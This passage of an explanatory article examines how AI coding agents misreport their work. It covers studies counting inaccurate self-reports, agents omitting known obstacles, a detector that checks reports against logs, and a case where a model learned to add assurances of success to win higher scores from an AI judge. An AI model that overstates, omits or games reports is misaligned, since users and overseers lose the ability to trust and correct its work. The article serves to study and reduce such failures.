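Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, covered many more sessions but counted only the problems that users objected to. They used a language model to search 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories, taken from SWE-chat and another public source, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or pushed back. Two experts checked a random sample of 200 episodes and judged 93% to be genuine.

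Agents reported their own work inaccurately in 22.58% of the episodes. This was the third most common problem, after violating an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). In over a quarter of the episodes with an inaccurate report, the agent had also broken an instruction, as when it said it had met a condition but hadn't.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, problems of all kinds became less frequent per user message, but inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of them. Agents could still have misreported less often. For example, if problems fell from 10 to 6 per hundred messages while the share involving an inaccurate report rose from 20% to 25%, inaccurate reports would have fallen from 2 to 1.5 per hundred messages.

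The growing share may also partly reflect a change in how people used agents. Command-line sessions became more common in the later months, and inaccurate reports made up 27% of the problems in those sessions, compared with 20% in code-editor sessions. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two kinds of session separately, the share still rose in both, but neither increase was statistically significant.

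They suggest that training rewards agents for correct code and for answers that sound finished, rather than for honest reporting, which is harder to measure. That would explain why coding errors have become a smaller part of the problem and inaccurate reports a larger one, but nobody has tested this explanation.

Counting only objections leaves out the false reports that users believed. There were about 3,640 episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, or fewer than 18 for every 100 sessions. In the random sample that Yang and colleagues examined, with one report per session, 37 in every 100 reports had an unfaithful claim. The gap may mean that users did not object to many unfaithful claims, but it is only weak evidence because the two studies used different methods and different mixtures of sessions.

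Both studies are also a little old, and newer models may report their work better or worse. The SWE-chat sessions that Tang and colleagues used date from January to April 2026, and Claude models wrote almost 95% of the responses whose model was known.

### What a correction costs

After a user challenged a claim, Yang and colleagues followed the conversation until the last activity that dealt with the problem.

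| Per case | Average | Median | One case in ten took at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further turns by the user | 4.29 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35.19 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

A few long cases raise the averages, so the median of five and a half minutes is a better guide to a typical correction. These times include only the agent's responses and tool runs. They exclude the gaps before each of the user's messages, when the user may have been reading, testing the program or doing something else, and they exclude everything before the challenge. The measured correction may therefore be only five minutes even if the clinic's programmer believes the report until eleven, when two patients are waiting for the same room.

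The false report did not cause all of this effort. After the agent said "Done", it still had to push the changes to the contributor's fork, but it would have had to do that anyway. If it had reported that the pull request still had conflicts, the user would not have had to discover the problem.

Users were also annoyed. A language model, whose labels the researchers reviewed, classed 40% of their messages in these cases as dissatisfied, compared with 18% of randomly chosen messages from other sessions. Excluding the first complaints, the figure was still 31%. Some of that annoyance was surely about software that didn't work, and an accurate report from the agent wouldn't have prevented it.

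Agents seldom corrected themselves. Of the problems of all kinds that Tang and colleagues could see resolved in the conversation, the agent resolved 91% after the developer pushed back and only 3% unprompted.

### Obstacles that the report leaves out

A report can also mislead without containing a false statement. Suppose the programmer asks an agent to import last year's bookings, and the file for December is missing. The agent imports the other eleven months and reports that it has built the import tool, tested it and loaded 8,412 bookings. All of this is true, but she will assume that the December bookings were loaded too.

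In November 2026, OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than the earlier GPT-6 Astra. The quotation is from the system card, OpenAI's safety document for the models, as relayed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). On most tests of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend, the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the increase in omissions on two tests and gives a missing file as an example of an obstacle. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent.

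Instructions help, which is encouraging because anyone can write them with little effort. But people who use the same models in other software won't necessarily get OpenAI's instructions, and those instructions substantially reduce omissions without eliminating them. The programmer could add her own line to every task, asking the agent to list anything it could not find, open or finish, and what it did instead.

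Efforts to stop false claims could make omissions worse, because an agent that learns only to avoid false statements can succeed by reporting less. Yang and colleagues discuss a report that listed seven places on a web page where an agent had supposedly added an explanatory pop-up, but one of them didn't have it. Withdrawing the whole list would remove the false claim, but it would also leave out the six pop-ups the agent did add. Yang and colleagues propose testing agents with three reports about the same work: one that overstates it, one that is accurate and one that is too cautious. All three would get the same marks for the work, but only the accurate one would get full marks for reporting.

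### Checking a report against the log

Since the log records what happened, a second program can compare the report with it. Yang and colleagues built one called FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra. It picks out the checkable statements in a report and looks for the relevant records, using the four categories as a guide to possible errors. It then judges each statement faithful or unfaithful and gives its evidence. It has access only to what happened before the report, so it can't rely on a user's later complaint.

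For comparison, they gave the same model the same reports and logs with a simple request: "Can you find any unfaithful claims in the report?" The researchers' own judgments served as the answer key for 2,356 claims in 409 reports. They published the results as percentages, which correspond to these numbers of claims:

| Method | Unfaithful, flagged | Unfaithful, missed | Faithful, wrongly flagged | Faithful, not flagged |
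|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDetector | 421 | 63 | 42 | 1,830 |
| Simple request | 289 | 195 | 78 | 1,794 |

FaithDetector caught 87% of the unfaithful claims and the simple request caught 60%. For someone reading a checked report, though, the more useful question is how far to trust a claim that the program didn't flag. FaithDetector left 63 + 1,830 = 1,893 claims unflagged, and 63 of these were unfaithful:

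*63 / 1,893 ≈ 3.3%*

With the simple request, the figure is

*195 / 1,989 ≈ 9.8%*

Before any check, 484 of the 2,356 claims (about 20.5%) were unfaithful. Among the claims that FaithDetector did not flag, about one in thirty was unfaithful, compared with about one in ten among those that the simple request did not flag.

Trusting a whole report is riskier than trusting a single claim, because a report contains nearly six claims on average. The 63 missed claims could be in as many as 63 of the 409 reports (15%), or in far fewer if some reports contain several. The 3.3% also depends on how many claims are unfaithful to begin with. If half of them were, and FaithDetector recognised both faithful and unfaithful claims as well as it does now, about 12% of the unflagged claims would be unfaithful.

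One agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", where more entries appear as the reader moves down, but the code used a "Load more" button. FaithDetector flagged the claim, while the simple request found nothing clearly wrong. FaithDetector can also be too strict. In another report, an agent claimed that a standard installation command had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, the command had succeeded, and the command normally creates that file, but FaithDetector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards.

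The comparison doesn't show why FaithDetector did better. It had the categories, but it also had to go through the report claim by claim, while the simple request let the model stop after finding one or two problems. A developer might get some of the benefit just by asking for a judgment on every claim. Yang and colleagues also warn that their annotations may share errors with the detector, which would make it look more accurate than it is.

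These programs can't check what isn't in the log. They can flag that a test with a stand-in doesn't prove that a plugin will start in the real program, but they can't determine whether it will. Logs may also become less informative. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, though their commands and the results can still be checked. A program that looks for false claims may also miss the December bookings, because the report contained no claim about December.

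Yang and colleagues caution that if developers use such a detector in training, agents may learn to evade it. They cite a system called Qwen-AgentWorld, in which a model that simulated the output of software tools learned to add assurances of success. An AI judge gave the model higher scores, although its simulations had become no more accurate.

### Twelve failed pushes and no agents

Checks can go wrong in a much simpler way. *While the human's away, do the agents slip into foul play?* (Yuvanelis, 2026) describes a script that started coding agents overnight, pushed their work to a remote repository and wrote a report for the morning. One morning's report described "a quiet night" in which no project had tasks ready. Below that was a list of twelve pieces of work that the script had supposedly failed to push, with a request for Yuvanelis to push them by hand.

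No agent had started that night. The program that ran them had moved the day before, so each attempt to launch one ended immediately with an error.

To detect unpushed work, the script compared the latest commit on the agent's branch with the latest commit on the remote copy of that branch. It treated any difference as a sign that the agent had made a commit that wasn't yet in the remote repository. But each agent got a new branch, which had no remote copy, so the lookup failed. The script discarded the error message and used the word "none" in place of the missing commit. No commit identifier is ever "none", so the two values always differed, and the script always treated the branch as having unpushed work.

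It then tried to push the nonexistent work, failed, and reported the failure. Two projects had tasks that night, and nothing marked the tasks as attempted, so the script tried each project six times before it reached its limit of twelve attempts. It waited a minute before checking on each agent, and these waits account for 720 of the 726 seconds the script ran. The run time made it look as though the agents had spent some time working.

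Yuvanelis had made the script send a report even after an empty night, so that a missing report would show that the script had stopped running. This was sensible, but it didn't help when the script was running but reporting incorrectly. Two nights earlier, twelve real coding sessions had all received the same "push failed" line, and Yuvanelis hadn't questioned it.

One of the agents wrote the repaired script the following night. It records the latest commit before an agent starts and compares it with the latest commit afterwards. If nothing has changed and the agent ran for less than 30 seconds, the script reports that the agent failed to start. Yuvanelis showed that this report can also be wrong by running a command that does nothing and immediately finishes successfully, which the script reported as a failed start.

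This example shows how missing information can lead a check to report a positive finding. It comes from one developer's homemade script, so we can't infer from it how often such checks fail. A fixed rule also repeats its mistake every time, and twelve identical lines may look more convincing than one. Yuvanelis recommends trying a check on a night that should produce a different answer. The clinic's programmer could do this with any automatic check by running it once on a task that no agent has touched.

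### Should she trust the report or look for herself?

The best argument for relying on reports is that they save time. The programmer can read one in a minute or two, and few people could read the full output of several agents every morning. Yang and colleagues also identified no unfaithful claim in most of their reports (273 of 435), and about four in five of the claims used to test the detector were faithful. A report may also be the only place where the programmer can find out why the agent chose one solution over another.

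But she can't tell a good report from a bad one by reading it. If her agents' reports are like those in the sample, and she receives three in a morning, the chance that at least one contains an unfaithful claim is

*1 − 0.6276³ ≈ 75%*

This assumes that the reports are independent, but reports from the same agent on the same program probably aren't. Mistakes can also spread when a task runs over several sessions, because the next agent often relies on notes from the last one. If "deployed and healthy" goes into the notes, perhaps nobody will check it again.

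Checking evidence directly is safer than trusting a report only if the evidence bears on the claim in question. The 225 tests really had passed, and the health check really had returned a healthy result, so someone who distrusted the reports and checked those instead would have reached the same wrong conclusions. Looking at the pull request settled one case, and checking which version was actually running settled the other.

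So the programmer should read the report for the agent's account of what it achieved, then directly check whatever she is about to rely on. Here, she should try to book the same room twice on the live site before the clinic opens. This takes a minute and gives better evidence than an hour spent reading the log, because it tests whether the new version, running on the live site, does what she asked for.

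Some results are harder to try out. One agent that Yang and colleagues describe had to make sure that a database kept certain indexes, which speed up searches, whether its tables were new, rebuilt or recovered. Two relevant tests passed, and the agent reported that all its tasks were complete. But the code didn't do this for tables that already had a particular kind of key, and a user might not encounter the problem for months. A detailed reading of the code or an automatic check of each claim is worth the trouble for claims about rare conditions, but usually not for catching a wrong count of to-do items.

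### What a good report should link to

Agents could make this checking easier by linking each important claim to its evidence. Yang and colleagues recommend that the agent state, for each claim, the exact version it concerns, the conditions under which the agent checked it, the record that supports it and what remains unverified. The table applies these recommendations to the cases above.

| Claim | What to link to | What to state beside it |
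|---|---|---|
| The task is finished | The place where the user expects the result, such as the pull request and its latest commit | Any part of the request that isn't done |
| The fix is live | The version now running, next to the version that contains the fix | Which site or server the agent checked |
| The tests pass | The command and its complete output | What the tests didn't cover, or replaced with a stand-in |
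| This was the cause | The observation that rules out other causes | That it is a guess, if there is no such observation |
| Something got in the way | The error message | What the agent did instead |

The last row matters because a reader can't follow a link to something the report doesn't mention. When another agent will continue the work, Yang and colleagues also want finished results and unfinished checks listed separately, so that the second agent doesn't confuse them.

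They haven't tested whether reports like this lead to better decisions. A report full of links may look so well supported that few people open the links. Putting the decisive line of evidence in the report itself would reduce this risk. In the Biome case, a user who saw the line about 236 checked files beside "All clean" could have noticed that the line contained nothing about errors.

A good report on the booking program could be four sentences long: "I changed how the program reserves rooms, and here is the commit. In a test with two simultaneous requests for one room, the program accepted one and refused the other. The live site is still running yesterday's version because I didn't have permission to restart it. Nobody has tried the fix with real bookings yet."
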